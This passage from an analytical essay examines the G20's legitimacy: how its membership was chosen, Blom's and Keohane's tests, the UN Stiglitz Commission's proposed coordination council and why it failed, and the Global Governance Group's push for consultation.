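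These measures would give outsiders better information and perhaps some power to embarrass the G20. The IMF part of the plan is less convincing, because a reformed IMF would be more accountable to its own members but the G20 would still be accountable to nobody outside it. Subacchi and Pickford themselves ask whether the IMF, with such a broad membership, should spend so much time working for one segment of it. They offer their plan as a stopgap and say that the world will ultimately need a "fully representative and legitimate structure".

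Kirton points instead to the engagement groups, through which business, trade unions, think tanks and others have put their views to the G20 since 2010. He sees them as a way to include people as well as states, and cites early evidence that the think tanks' group has influenced the leaders' work. But a leader who ignores an engagement group faces no penalty, so on Keohane's test the groups do not make the G20 accountable.

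### Its membership follows no consistent criterion

The last charge rests on the idea that similar cases should be treated alike. A group that admits Argentina and leaves out Poland should be able to name a relevant difference between them. If it cannot, Poland's exclusion is arbitrary, whatever one thinks about consent or representation.

Kirton flatly denies this. He says the G20 had "clear, innovative membership criteria" that required a member to be large enough, and closely enough connected to other economies, to harm the whole system if it had a financial crisis and to help rescue others from one. In his view, no other country has met the test since. These criteria are relevant, but they came with no thresholds, and the draft lists he described in 1999 differed on four of the eventual members. He also says the founders selected Nigeria, which never took its place, whereas in Wade's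 story the two officials crossed Nigeria out. Subacchi and Pickford note that size is an unreliable guide to systemic importance, citing Greece, a small economy whose debts had huge effects elsewhere.

In 2011 they also pointed out that Switzerland's output of $523 billion was higher than Saudi Arabia's, Argentina's or South Africa's. The table extends that comparison to every economy without its own seat, using the IMF's April 2026 estimates at market exchange rates.

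| Economy without its own G20 seat | Output in 2026 ($ billion) | G20 countries with smaller economies |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 2,085 | Turkey, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Argentina, South Africa |
| Netherlands | 1,424 | Saudi Arabia, Argentina, South Africa |
| Switzerland | 1,136 | Argentina, South Africa |
| Poland | 1,133 | Argentina, South Africa |
| Taiwan | 1,020 | Argentina, South Africa |
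| Belgium | 773 | Argentina, South Africa |
| Israel, Sweden, Ireland, Singapore, United Arab Emirates, Norway, Austria, Thailand, Colombia, Malaysia, Vietnam, Bangladesh, Philippines, Denmark | 747 (Israel) to 499 (Denmark) | South Africa |

South Africa, at $489 billion, has the world's 39th-largest economy, behind 20 that have no seat of their own. Eight of those 20 belong to the EU and so have indirect representation. Taiwan is not a UN member, and China would presumably veto it. Some of the gaps are also too small to matter, such as Belgium's lead of less than 1 percent over Argentina. Market exchange rates also overstate the size of economies with expensive currencies, such as Switzerland's.

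Still, the membership is less random than the table makes it look. If one ranks the UN's members by output and leaves out all EU countries except Germany, France and Italy, since the EU has a seat, the top 19 are the G20's member countries, with Switzerland in place of South Africa. Regional balance explains that exception, since South Africa has the largest economy in Africa. The fit is surprisingly good for a list that officials drew up in 1999.

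It is not much of a defence, however. Nobody announced this rule in 1999, and one can nearly always find a rule to fit a list afterwards. The fit also changes over time. Saudi Arabia was behind Switzerland in 2011 and is ahead of it now. The rule also assumes that Germany, France and Italy should have seats in addition to the Union's, which was one of the things Støre objected to.

### Blom's study of "rightful membership"

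Blom, a political economist at Sheffield, tested the membership more systematically. He argues that we must know what a group is for before we can judge whether it has the right members. From earlier scholarship he takes three roles for the G7 and G20: making room for rising powers, managing risks in global finance, and steering the technical bodies that write financial rules. For rising powers, he measured output, trade, foreign direct investment and official currency reserves. For finance, he measured bank assets, stock market value, share of international finance and currency trading. For the steering role, he counted seats or votes in the IMF, the Financial Stability Board, the Basel Committee and IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators.

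His data run from 1985 to 2019. For most of the economic and financial measures, he compared the total for the G20's 19 countries with the total for the 19 highest-ranking countries on that measure. A score of 100 percent would mean that the G20 had exactly the top 19.

| Measure | 1999 | 2008 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 96.3% | 96.1% | 97.9% |
| Goods exports | 82.4% | 85.7% | 85.9% |
| Foreign direct investment | 82.4% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
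| Bank assets | 96.9% | 89.7% | 94.7% |
| Share of international finance | 78.0% | 69.8% | 66.7% |

The G20's membership matches the ranking of economies by output most closely and the ranking by international finance least closely, which is strange for a group that finance ministers created after a financial crisis. Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore and Switzerland were left out, though all had good claims to membership based on trade and finance. Blom infers that the founders mainly wanted to include rising powers.

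The G20's membership came to fit its steering role only after 2008, as the technical bodies let in the countries that the G20's founders had picked. In 2008 the G7 countries held 81 percent of the national seats in the forum that became the Financial Stability Board. By 2019 the G20 countries held 86 percent of the board's national seats.

Blom finds it hard to defend how the G7 chose the G20's members but concludes that the membership itself is rightful. Together the members dominate the world economy, and for any given role, no outsider has a stronger claim on every measure.

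The first of these tests is very easy to pass. The United States and China produce more than half of the G20 countries' combined output, so the smaller members barely affect the total. On the 2026 figures, the G20 scores 97.8 percent for output. If Nauru and Tuvalu, two of the world's smallest economies, replaced Argentina and South Africa, it would still score 96.5 percent. A measure that changes so little after such a swap cannot show that the last few seats went to the right countries. The second test is lenient too, because a member with low rankings keeps its seat unless a single rival outranks it on every measure. Spain was in the top 20 on several measures of both kinds, and Blom treats its permanent guest place as solving the problem. His study does show that the G20 includes the biggest economies, but the dispute about arbitrariness concerns its smallest members.

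### Keohane's six standards

In 2006 Keohane and the philosopher Allen Buchanan published an account of what gives global institutions the right to govern, which scholars of the subject often use as a starting point. Kirton's summary of Keohane's 2011 version lists six standards. An institution should not violate basic human rights. It should be inclusive, or "open to all peoples who are willing to participate" in its goals. It should act on true beliefs and let outsiders understand what it does. It should be accountable in the three-part sense above. It should be compatible with democracy inside countries. Finally, it should produce better results than any feasible alternative, or than no institution at all.

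The G20 meets the first standard, since its communiqués violate nobody's basic rights, even if some of its members do at home. It clearly fails on inclusiveness, because Poland has been willing to join for some 17 years. It is moderately open, since it publishes its communiqués but meets in private, though Blom judges it more transparent than the G7. Its record on democracy is mixed. The tax lists pushed elected governments in Costa Rica and Uruguay to promise new laws within months, but they also helped other elected governments collect taxes that their parliaments had approved.

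The G20 does best on the final standard, which is whether it did better than the alternatives. Its crisis results and its improvement on the G7 did not answer the earlier objections, because they cannot show that anyone consented to the G20, but they are directly relevant here. It probably did do better in 2008, when the G7 had too little of the world economy and nobody could have organised a new body in three weeks. The case is much weaker for the years since. A group with shared seats might do better, and the main obstacle to one is that the present members would have to agree to it, so they cannot fairly dismiss it as unfeasible.

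Kirton rejects Keohane's emphasis on inclusiveness. He says everyone has a right to meet in groups that the rest of the world has no right to attend. That is true, and it justifies the G20 as long as its members only talk or coordinate their own policies. But it does not justify penalties against people who were not invited, and Bhattacharya drew roughly the same line.

Kirton also replaces Keohane's definition of legitimacy as the "right to rule" with the "rightness of the rule", which he measures partly by whether the G20 has accomplished its missions of financial stability and globalisation for all. This makes the G20's case much easier, but it answers a different question. It is also slightly awkward for Kirton, who criticises Keohane for confusing legitimacy with effectiveness.

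### Who accepts the G20?

Whether other people accept the G20's right to govern is a separate question, which researchers can answer by asking them. Blom, citing work by Clara Brandi and others, reports that elites in the rising powers with G20 seats have a positive view of its legitimacy, while non-members are dissatisfied with its membership. He adds that individual non-members rarely claim a seat based on the size of their own economies, and instead form groups and cite their combined weight. The public may see the G20 differently from elites, and Blom lists public opinion in different regions as a subject for further research. He wonders whether people in developing countries judge the G20 by how it treats rising powers, and people in rich countries by how it handles financial crises.

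Kirton uses summit attendance as indirect evidence of legitimacy. Every leader attended the first three summits, about 90 percent attended the next ones, and usually 95 percent attended from 2016. In 2019 he noted that Donald Trump had not missed any. By that measure, Trump's boycott of the 2025 Johannesburg summit counts against the G20. But attendance shows only what members think of the G20, and most members' approval is not in dispute.

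Støre's later career suggests how much acceptance can depend on access. He became prime minister in 2021, and Norway attended the G20 as a guest in 2024 and 2025. Guest status had given Norway "greater opportunity to exert influence", he said in the Norwegian Office of the Prime Minister's *Prime Minister Støre to participate in G20 Summit* (2025). Two days later, in the same office's *The Prime Minister's contribution to the publication* (2025), he called the group "a cornerstone in global governance", though he still wanted it to respect the "unique legitimacy" of universal institutions. No international body had appointed the G20 since 2010, so by his argument that year its right to govern was no stronger. His main worry about numbers had also reversed. There were now more participants around the table, he wrote, "and maybe too much".

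## What did the UN's Stiglitz Commission propose, and what became of it?

The General Assembly is the universal body that critics of the G20 most often have in mind. In the autumn of 2008 its president, Miguel d'Escoto Brockmann, tried to make it the centre of the response to the financial crisis. D'Escoto was a Catholic priest who had been Nicaragua's foreign minister under the left-wing Sandinistas. On 18 October, the day Sarkozy visited Bush at Camp David, he announced a task force to review the world's financial system. He chose Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics and former chief economist of the World Bank, as its chairman, as UN News reported in *General Assembly President sets up task force to review global financial system* (2008).

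At an Assembly panel on 30 October, two weeks before the Washington summit, d'Escoto said it was time to stop treating the world economy as "the private dominion of some exclusive clubs" (BusinessGhana, *UN role stressed at panel discussion on addressing global financial crisis*). Asked whether the G7, the G8 or the G20 would do most about the crisis, he answered, "I prefer the G192." The UN then had 192 members. Wade's *The G192 Report* (2012), a sympathetic history of the commission, quotes the remark. It adds that the UN's Secretary-General normally appoints such expert groups, and that d'Escoto's larger aim was to strengthen the Assembly, where developing countries have a majority.

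### Eighteen experts

The commission had 18 members, according to the United Nations' *The Commission of Experts of the President of the UN General Assembly* (2009). Ten came from G20 countries, seven came from countries without a seat, and one was a UN official. Egypt, Nigeria and Colombia, which G7 officials had reportedly crossed off the G20's list in 1999, each had a member. The members included Egypt's finance minister, Youssef Boutros-Ghali, who also chaired the IMF's main committee of ministers; Germany's development minister, Heidemarie Wieczorek-Zeul; and the central bank governors of Malaysia, Nigeria and Tanzania. But Stiglitz told them at their first meeting that each was there "in your personal capacity", so a minister's signature did not commit a government.

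D'Escoto asked the commission to explain the causes of the crisis, assess its effects on all countries and recommend reforms of the financial system. Governments meeting in Doha in December 2008 had agreed to hold a UN conference, and the commission's report was meant to inform it. The commission first met in New York in January 2009 and issued draft recommendations on 19 March, two weeks before the G20's London summit. D'Escoto had planned to distribute the final report in April, but it is dated 21 September, almost three months after the conference.

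Funding the commission was one difficulty. The UN's general budget paid for none of its work, and by Wade's account the president's own budget would not have covered a single meeting. He writes that most of the money came from member states whose names have not been made public, but this seems at least partly mistaken. In his foreword to the United Nations' *Report of the Commission of Experts* (2009), d'Escoto thanked Algeria, the Netherlands and two G20 members, China and Germany, for their financial and political support.

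### The case for a "G192"

The commission's argument begins with how the crisis spread from the United States to Europe and beyond. Countries that had managed their economies well and bought no bad mortgages still lost exports, investment and the money their migrants sent home, in what the commission called "a crisis they had no role in making". Most of these countries also lacked the money for their own stimulus programmes.

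The rich countries' remedies could make matters worse for everyone else. When a government borrows to stimulate its economy, people spend some of the money on imports, so foreigners receive part of the benefit while its own taxpayers carry all the debt. Each government therefore has a reason to spend too little, or to steer the spending towards domestic firms. Bank rescues also favoured rich countries, because lenders would trust a poor country's guarantee of its banks much less than an identical one from the United States. National governments had little reason to count such costs to others, and their promises to each other were weak. Stiglitz told the Assembly in March that 17 of the G20's members had adopted protectionist policies since promising in November not to, according to the United Nations' *Economic Globalization Outpacing Political Globalization, Commission Chief Says* (2009).

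From this the commission concluded that all countries, not a "self-selected group", must decide how to reform the world's economic institutions. It used that phrase for the G7, the G8, the G10, the G20 and even the G24, which speaks for developing countries. Smaller groups could make proposals, but the decision had to rest with institutions that had broad political legitimacy, which in the commission's view only the UN had. The commission did not want 192 governments in every meeting, so it accepted that working committees could negotiate if states chose their members democratically, as parliaments do.

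The economic half of this argument is strong, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the slogan suggests. Only large economies could deliver a global stimulus, so a meeting of them was a sensible place to arrange one. Wider consent is needed when governments rewrite rules that others must live under, and the final report mostly limits its demand for consent to those decisions. It describes the commission's work as complementary to the G20's. Bhattacharya later took a very similar position, that the G20 may propose but universal organisations must decide.

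The commission and the G20 sometimes wanted the same policy. In its March draft, *Recommendations by the Commission of Experts* (UN General Assembly, 2009), the commission urged "strong incentives" for tax havens to reform, such as restrictions on transactions with their banks. The G20 threatened similar penalties two weeks later. But the commission wanted to strengthen a UN tax committee for the purpose, and it referred explicitly to havens in rich countries as well as poor ones.

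### The Global Economic Coordination Council

The commission's main institutional proposal was a new body, the Global Economic Coordination Council. In the March draft, the council would meet annually at the level of heads of state and government and offer "a democratically representative alternative to the G-20". The September description omits the annual summit and that phrase, but the proposal is otherwise much the same.

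The council would rank equally with the General Assembly and the Security Council, rather than report to the Assembly as a committee does. The Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), the UN body that is supposed to coordinate this work, would keep its traditional functions. The commission saw a need for a body above ECOSOC, which in practice had dealt with the UN's own funds and programmes and had little influence over the IMF or the World Bank.

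States would share seats in constituencies, as they do on the IMF's board, so that "all continents and all major economies" were represented. The council also had to be small enough for real discussion. The commission did not specify the number of seats, the voting rule or how to draw up the constituencies. Stiglitz said at the launch of the final report that the Assembly would have to settle the details, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference to Launch Report of General Assembly President's Expert Commission* (2009). These details were the most likely to cause disputes, and later designers of shared-seat systems had to work them out.

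The council's relation to the IMF is the boldest and vaguest part of the plan. The commission wanted the council to have "a mandate over" the whole UN system in economic, social and environmental matters, which it took to include the IMF and the World Bank. It also wanted to bring in the World Trade Organization, which is formally separate. But the tasks it listed were mild: to assess developments, provide leadership, seek consistency between the organisations, promote their accountability and identify gaps. None of these would let the council overrule the IMF's board. The IMF would take part in the council's work, and the council would check whether the IMF was monitoring the large economies properly.

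The commission also proposed changing how voting works at the IMF. Every member has some "basic" votes regardless of its wealth, but these had shrunk from 11.3 percent of all votes in 1944 to 2.1 percent in the mid-2000s. A reform agreed in 2008 would raise them only to 5.5 percent. The commission wanted to increase them further and to require a double majority, of votes and of member countries, for more decisions.

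The commission proposed a panel of experts as an immediate first step. It would be modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments, and would likewise do no research of its own. The economists on the panel would come from every continent. They would look for risks to the whole economy, warn of them early and point out weaknesses in the institutions. Stiglitz told the Assembly in March that an independent panel would first identify the problems and a political body would then deal with them.

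The commission also wanted to replace the dollar as the world's main reserve currency. Governments hold reserves as protection against a crisis, and since they hold them largely in dollars, poor countries end up lending to the United States at low interest. The commission proposed regular issues of an international reserve asset, much like an expanded version of the IMF's Special Drawing Rights.

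Creating the council would probably have required an amendment to the UN Charter, which lists the organisation's principal organs. An amendment takes effect only when two-thirds of UN members ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Those five (the United States, Britain, France, China and Russia) already had seats in the G20.

### The fight over the draft

Before a UN conference, the Assembly's president normally appoints two ambassadors to consult the member states and prepare a text. D'Escoto chose Frank Majoor of the Netherlands and Camillo Gonsalves of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, who submitted a draft on 6 May 2009. Two days later, d'Escoto presented the Assembly with a different draft. Majoor protested that d'Escoto had not consulted him or Gonsalves about it, and said he might have to reconsider his role. The EU, Canada and the United States also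 objected to the procedure, while Cuba, Ecuador, Venezuela, Syria and Iran wanted to negotiate from d'Escoto's text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly President Calls for Unity* (2009).

D'Escoto's draft called for nine new global institutions, according to MacFarquhar's New York Times report *At U.N., a Sandinista's Plan for Recovery* (2009). Several came from the commission, including the coordination council and authorities for financial regulation and for competition. The draft also suggested an open-ended process that d'Escoto himself would steer. MacFarquhar reported that most Assembly members wanted existing institutions to give more attention to their troubles and did not want to overturn the market economy. Even some developing countries were annoyed. Egypt's ambassador, Maged Abdelaziz, complained that the plan asked too much of the UN's staff "and nothing from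 the member states".

D'Escoto replied that he had kept nearly all the ambassadors' substantive points and that his critics were hiding behind procedure. At a press conference in Geneva, he said European governments had tried since Doha to block the conference and then to delay it until he had left office (Raja (2009), *UNGA President Defends His Outcome Document for Crisis Meet*). Venezuela's delegate raised a substantive objection to the ambassadors' draft, quoting Gonsalves as saying that it did not take account of the views of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN.

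The Assembly postponed the conference from 1 June to 24 June to allow time for a compromise. In *Big UN conference on the global crisis is postponed* (2009), Green, of the charity Oxfam, called the drafting "chaotic" and described the new text as half as long and much weaker. He found that the council was the only one of the commission's big ideas to have survived "more or less unscathed" in the draft as of 28 May.

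It was gone by 22 June, when the negotiators accepted a final text after talks that ran until 4.30 the previous morning. According to an account carried by Global Policy Forum, which monitors the UN, the Group of 77 tried to write in a major role for the UN while the United States and the EU "played a blocking game". By the same account, drafts circulated freely and campaigners could talk to the negotiators throughout, whereas the G20 had prepared its London summit in secret.

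### What the conference agreed

More than 170 of the 192 member states took part, 60 of them at cabinet level, according to d'Escoto in the United Nations' *Delegates Called on to Translate Bold New Framework into Effective Action*. Few heads of government came, but Ecuador's president did, and he denounced the economic order as a "clan of the powerful". Two days before the opening, The Times of London had set the tone for much of the Western coverage with the headline on Bone's article, *Latin radicals take centre stage at UN summit snubbed by the West* (2009).

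Delegates adopted the United Nations' *Outcome of the Conference on the World Financial and Economic Crisis* (2009) by consensus on 26 June. The table compares it with the commission's March recommendations.

| The commission's proposal | The conference's text |
|---|---|
| A Global Economic Coordination Council | Nothing |
| A panel of experts on the world economy | ECOSOC to consider "the possible establishment" of a temporary panel |
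| A new global reserve system | Notes calls by "many States" for further study |
| 1 percent of rich countries' stimulus packages for developing countries | An examination of "mechanisms" for providing adequate resources |
| Global authorities for financial regulation and competition | Nothing |
| A procedure for restructuring governments' debts, possibly with a bankruptcy court | States to explore the need for "a more structured framework" |
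| Freedom for developing countries to manage flows of capital | Temporary restrictions, as a last resort |
| An open process for choosing the heads of the IMF and World Bank | Accepted, with selection on merit |

On reserves, the negotiators acknowledged only "the importance of seeking consensus on the parameters of such a study", without agreeing to the study itself. They supported more votes for developing countries at the IMF and asked the Assembly to set up a working group to follow up on the conference. On tax, they called for the "equal treatment of all jurisdictions" and for standards that did not discriminate. This call came twelve weeks after the London lists and sounds like a reply to them.

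The text also shows how firmly the G20 had established itself as the body with the money. Governments acknowledged the G20's $1.1 trillion London package, noted that only $50 billion of it was specifically for low-income countries, and called on the G20 to keep its promises and consider doing more. They resolved to strengthen the UN's role "while recognizing the decisions taken by the G20".

### "Expertise or mandate"

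The United States joined the consensus but then made clear that it thought it had agreed to little. In *Statement by John F. Sammis, Alternate Head of Delegation*, Sammis (2009) said the IMF and the World Bank had governing structures independent of the UN, and that only their shareholders could reform them. He said the UN lacked the "expertise or mandate" to host a useful discussion of reserve systems, those two institutions or the wider financial architecture, and that its strengths were its development work and its presence in poor countries.

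Canada's delegate agreed and said his government could not support a formal UN role in the financial system, according to Muchhala and Raman's *UN finance conference adopts outcome document, but differences remain*. Japan called the text a "milestone" but also wanted the IMF and the World Bank to handle their own reform. The EU's delegate praised the text as ambitious. Sudan, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, welcomed it as a good basis and declined to dwell on its faults. Cuba called it "far below what is required". Jamaica, speaking for the Caribbean states, valued the chance for small islands to speak at all.

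Sammis was right about the law. The IMF's members govern it under its own treaty, and an Assembly resolution cannot change their votes. But no treaty gives the G20 authority over the IMF either, so if the lack of a mandate disqualified the UN, it should have disqualified the G20 as well. In the same statement, Sammis cited the London summit's support for a $250 billion issue of Special Drawing Rights, which is an IMF decision. G20 governments could carry that decision through because they held most of the IMF's votes, an advantage over the Assembly that the word "mandate" rather obscures.

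The claim about expertise is also only half convincing. Finance ministries do know more about bank capital than diplomats in New York, and d'Escoto's draft did not inspire confidence. But his commission included central bankers and the chairman of the IMF's own ministerial committee, and it pointed out that the IMF had failed to give early warning of the crisis. During the negotiations, the Group of 77's chief negotiator, Lumumba Di-Aping of Sudan, got round the objection by proposing to replace "United Nations" with "Member States" wherever the text said who would do the work. D'Escoto recounts this in his foreword and says nobody dared argue that the member states lacked the competence to discuss the world economy.

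### Why was the council never created?

The UN General Assembly's *Establishment of an ad hoc open-ended working group of the General Assembly* (2009) created the working group on 31 July 2009. D'Escoto's one-year term ended in September. Wade reports that d'Escoto's successor, Ali Treki of Libya, had promised to continue the project but dropped it on taking office. Wade also reports that Western states rejected a proposal for the commission to report back the following year. The commission's final report appeared in the same week as the G20's Pittsburgh summit, where the leaders declared their group the premier forum. No head of any major organisation outside the UN attended the UN's main follow-up, a two-day debate in May 2012.

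Opposition from the major powers is the best-supported explanation. Sammis's statement puts the American position on record. Wade says Timothy Geithner, then US Treasury Secretary, who had helped draw up the G20's membership in 1999, was "adamantly opposed" to accepting the conference text at all. He also says Britain's ambassador to the UN, John Sawers, arranged for diplomats to telephone nearly all the commission's members and urge them to resign, though none did. Wade gives no source for the calls and was plainly on the commission's side, so those details deserve some caution. The West was also less united than he suggests. Germany and the Netherlands helped pay for the commission, and Wieczorek-Zeul publicly supported the council in March. But if a Charter amendment needed both American and British ratification, either country could have blocked it without the rest of the West.

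D'Escoto's conduct did damage, though probably more to the conference than to the council. By replacing the ambassadors' draft with his own, he gave his opponents a reasonable complaint about procedure, lost three weeks and obscured a serious proposal by presenting it with eight others. He also gave 192 governments a text prepared without them, roughly what he accused the G20 of doing. However, the council was still in a compromise text in late May, after most of his other institutions had been dropped, and it disappeared in the ordinary negotiations that followed. If d'Escoto is right that European governments had resisted the conference since Doha, their resistance began well before he gave them cause.

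Neither side was ahead on 18 October 2008, but the G20's finance ministers had been meeting for nine years, and it had a ready list of whom to invite. Its leaders had met once before the commission held its first session and twice before the UN conference opened. By then they had promised the IMF an extra $500 billion, which Green thought made it hard to move the IMF's role to the UN. This head start explains why governments worked through the G20 in 2009, but does less to explain why they never returned to the proposal for a council, which the commission had always described as a longer-term project.

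It is harder to show that developing countries with G20 seats let the council proposal fail. They had a motive, since Brazil, India and South Africa each had their own seat in the G20 and might have had to share one in the council. In the UN's summary of the argument on 8 May, every government that defended d'Escoto's draft lacked a G20 seat. The only emerging economy from the G20 in the summary was Turkey, whose delegate was concerned about the timing of the round tables. But absence from a press summary is weak evidence of a country's position, and China had helped to fund the commission. Countries without G20 seats did not push very hard for the council either. When the text was adopted, Sudan listed the Group of 77's priorities as the working group, the expert panel and a stronger UN role in coordination. The following March, the 23 states in Singapore's Global Governance Group asked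 the G20 only to consult them.

American and British opposition would have been enough to stop the council even without the other causes. The G20's early success made the council easier to oppose, because governments that needed money quickly could seek it elsewhere.

### Did the commission have a stronger mandate than the G20?

The commission is open to some of the same objections it made to the G20. D'Escoto set it up on his own initiative, and he acknowledged its "unofficial status" in his foreword. He chose the members for their expertise and their sensitivity to countries at different stages of development, criteria that are no easier to test than the G20's "systemically significant economies". Most UN member states had no national on it, and nobody had elected the people who served. Stiglitz said in September that the group had no political accountability and that this had let it work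 quickly despite its diversity, which is much the same argument that defenders of the G20 make for informality.

The commission arguably had less authority than the G20, whose member governments can at least commit their own countries. But it also needed much less, because it only gave advice. It could not put Singapore on a list or threaten anyone with a tax, and it sent its recommendations to a body in which every state had a vote.

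The conference had a far better mandate than either of them. Governments had agreed at Doha to hold it, nearly nine-tenths of the UN's members took part, and the Assembly endorsed the outcome on 9 July. By the commission's own principle, that outcome outranked the commission's recommendations, and it did not include the council. D'Escoto could reply that the negotiators worked by consensus, so a few large states could block a proposal that most members might have accepted. That is a fair complaint, but it applies to the universal body he wanted to put in charge. Bolivia had a seat at the conference, which it would not have had at a G20 summit, but the United States could still block what it opposed.

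## What did small states ask for, and what did guest seats give them?

The governments that defended d'Escoto's draft in 2009 wanted the UN to take over much of the G20's work. Singapore instead accepted that the G20 would go on making decisions and tried to get non-members a hearing first. Cooper writes that Singapore was already arranging meetings with other non-members during the London summit of April 2009, when the tax lists appeared. Chowdhury (2010) writes in *The Global Governance Group (‘3G’) and Singaporean Leadership* that from July Singapore's ambassador to the UN, Vanu Gopala Menon, held meetings in New York with "like-minded" colleagues. Chowdhury, who had been Bangladesh's foreign minister until 2009, spoke to Menon for the paper.

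Singapore's foreign minister, George Yeo, looked for more partners at the World Economic Forum in Davos, probably in January 2010. Chowdhury dates the meeting to early 2009, but that year's forum took place before the London summit, and the article he cites is from February 2010. Liechtenstein's foreign minister, Aurelia Frick, came up with the name Global Governance Group, which Yeo shortened to 3G so that it would not sound "too grandiloquent". Yeo conceded that "power itself confers legitimacy", but he thought small countries could do something about their weakness, because in international politics "what isn't organised and what isn't heard tend to matter less".

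The group's letters to the UN list 23 members in March 2010. Kuwait, Peru, Slovenia and Vietnam had joined by September, when the group sent the G20 its views on development (Global Governance Group, 2010). Finland and Montenegro had brought the total to 29 by October 2011, when the group wrote again (Global Governance Group, 2011), and Luxembourg has since become the 30th member. Chowdhury's list from May 2010 instead has 28 countries, including Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and Sweden, none of which signed that year's letters. Perhaps they attended Menon's meetings but did not want to sign.

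States had reasons to join besides the tax lists. In the abstract for his conference paper *The Global Governance Group/3G Initiative*, Cooper suggests that some members wanted to offset a regional rival's promotion to the G20: Saudi Arabia for Qatar, Argentina for Chile and arguably Indonesia for Singapore. He compares the group to a trade union, which bargains for specific concessions rather than trying to overthrow the firm.

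### Engagement or rejection

Other governments did want to abolish the G20. Cooper's main example is the Bolivarian Alliance for the Americas (ALBA), a left-wing bloc founded by Venezuela and Cuba, whose members rejected the G20 outright. Both founders had defended d'Escoto's draft. The case for rejection is that a self-appointed group has no right to make decisions for others, and a country that asks it for a hearing accepts that it does.

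Singapore readily conceded that point and even used it to bargain. Yeo told his parliament in March 2010 that his country took part in the 3G "to help the G20 assume greater legitimacy". Cooper describes the exchange similarly, saying that the small states had little power over the G20 but could offer it acceptance in return for access. This goes further than the requests for membership that Kirton counts as evidence of the G20's legitimacy, because the 3G openly offered its endorsement, though only on behalf of its own members.

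The ALBA countries' position was more consistent, but they gained little from it. The council they might have preferred to the G20 was no longer in the UN's text by June 2009. G20 officials later began to brief the General Assembly, largely because of a campaign the ALBA countries had not joined, and ALBA's diplomats could attend like everyone else.

### The March 2010 letter

Menon sent the group's proposals to the UN Secretary-General on 11 March 2010. In the letter the Global Governance Group credited the G20 with helping to avert a depression and did not ask for permanent seats, votes or a published rule for choosing members. It had five requests:

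- The G20 should recognise the UN's "unquestioned legitimacy", and its decisions should complement and strengthen the UN.
- It should consult all UN members before each summit, and the host should report to them afterwards.
- The UN Secretary-General should have a formal place at summits, and his sherpa a formal place at the preparatory meetings.
- Non-members should be able to join ministers' meetings and working groups on subjects of specific concern to them, an arrangement the group called "variable geometry".
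- Regional organisations, such as the African Union's commission and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), should attend regularly and take a full part.

Most of these are requests for regular attention. The G20 already gave non-members some attention, but only when a host chose to. Surprisingly, then, the group told the G20 in October 2011 to "maintain its informal nature". It argued that informality let the G20 respond quickly in a crisis, include outsiders on particular issues and build the political will for difficult reforms. It also wanted the G20 to keep to economic and financial questions.

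Those reasons are sensible, but they are in tension with the March letter. The 3G was asking for predictable treatment from a body that it wanted to keep free of rules, and governments usually write a rule to make one chairman keep another's promises. Without one, the 3G would have to win the same concessions again from each new host.

### Briefings at the UN

The request for consultation was the most successful. The General Assembly's president for 2010–11 was Joseph Deiss, a former president of Switzerland, which belonged to the 3G. He made the UN's role in global governance the theme of that year's debate and held a series of informal meetings on the G20's plans and results, according to the United Nations (2011). On 16 November 2010, four days after the Seoul summit, South Korean and French officials jointly briefed the members. In *Statement by Ambassador Vanu Gopala Menon*, Menon (2010)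 said he believed this was the first joint briefing by the hosts of one summit and the next.

In Seoul the G20's leaders also acknowledged "the necessity to consult with the wider international community" and promised to do so more systematically. A year later, in a report that France had asked him to write for the Cannes summit, the British prime minister David Cameron endorsed the 3G's proposal for regular briefings. By March 2013 briefings before and after summits were a regular practice, according to the Secretary-General in the United Nations' *Global economic governance and development* (2013). The briefings have continued, and Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global Governance Group (3G)* lists statements the group made at those given by Italy in 2021, Indonesia in 2022 and Brazil in 2024. South Africa's sherpa gave a briefing in March 2025, eight months before the Johannesburg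 summit, early enough for comments to make a difference.

The General Assembly's resolutions contributed less than they might appear to. Resolution 65/94, *The United Nations in global governance* (UN General Assembly, 2011), which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 8 December 2010, never mentions the G20. Its three short paragraphs reaffirm the UN's central role, put the subject on the following year's agenda and ask for a report. Fifty-one countries sponsored the draft (UN General Assembly, 2010), including three G20 members, Australia, Italy and Mexico, and others signed later. Cooper nevertheless treats the resolution as the breakthrough by which the UN formally acknowledged the G20. He credits the 3G's numbers, since opponents in the Group of 77 would have had to break with a large part of the membership.

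Cooper's description fits a later resolution much better. In July 2013, after consultations led by Chile's ambassador, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 67/289, *The United Nations in global economic governance* (2013), which named the G20, called for "flexible and regular interaction" with it and welcomed the informal briefings. According to IISD (2013), a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the Assembly's president, Vuk Jeremić, called it the first UN legislative act to acknowledge that the decisions of such groupings have global implications. The Assembly had already referred to the G20's decisions in the outcome of the June 2009 conference, but it had not set out how the two bodies should deal with each other.

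Even this resolution placed no duty on the G20. The Assembly invited its president to keep inviting the G20's representatives, who could decline.

The 3G also wanted to influence the G20's decisions, not just hear about them. In 2011 it asked the G20 to report on how its consultations had "shaped G-20 deliberations and decisions", which would have let outsiders check whether the consultations had any effect. In September 2012 its ministers called on the G20 to go beyond consultation and find ways to include non-members' views in its decisions. In April 2013 the UN held a debate on how to make communication with the G20 more regular. The United Nations (2013) programme for that day allotted Russia's sherpa one hour for a briefing and questions from member states.

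Brazil went furthest. In September 2024 it opened the year's second meeting of G20 foreign ministers to every UN member and held it at UN headquarters in New York. The Global Governance Group's (3G) *G20 Foreign Ministers Meeting* (2024) commended the decision. A meeting open to 193 governments cannot give any of them much time, and the 3G dealt with this by making one statement for all 30 of its members. South Africa held a similar meeting in 2025, and the Global Governance Group (2025) urged future presidencies to continue the practice.

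The group's ministers also meet the G20's troika each September. India, Brazil and South Africa all attended in 2024. In its account of the 2025 meeting, the group thanked South Africa and Brazil for taking part but did not mention the United States, the troika's third member, which was to take over the G20 presidency that December.

### The Secretary-General's place

The 3G wanted a permanent place for the Secretary-General because he came closest to representing everybody. It admitted that he could not speak for individual governments, but thought he could "convey the broad sense of the membership".

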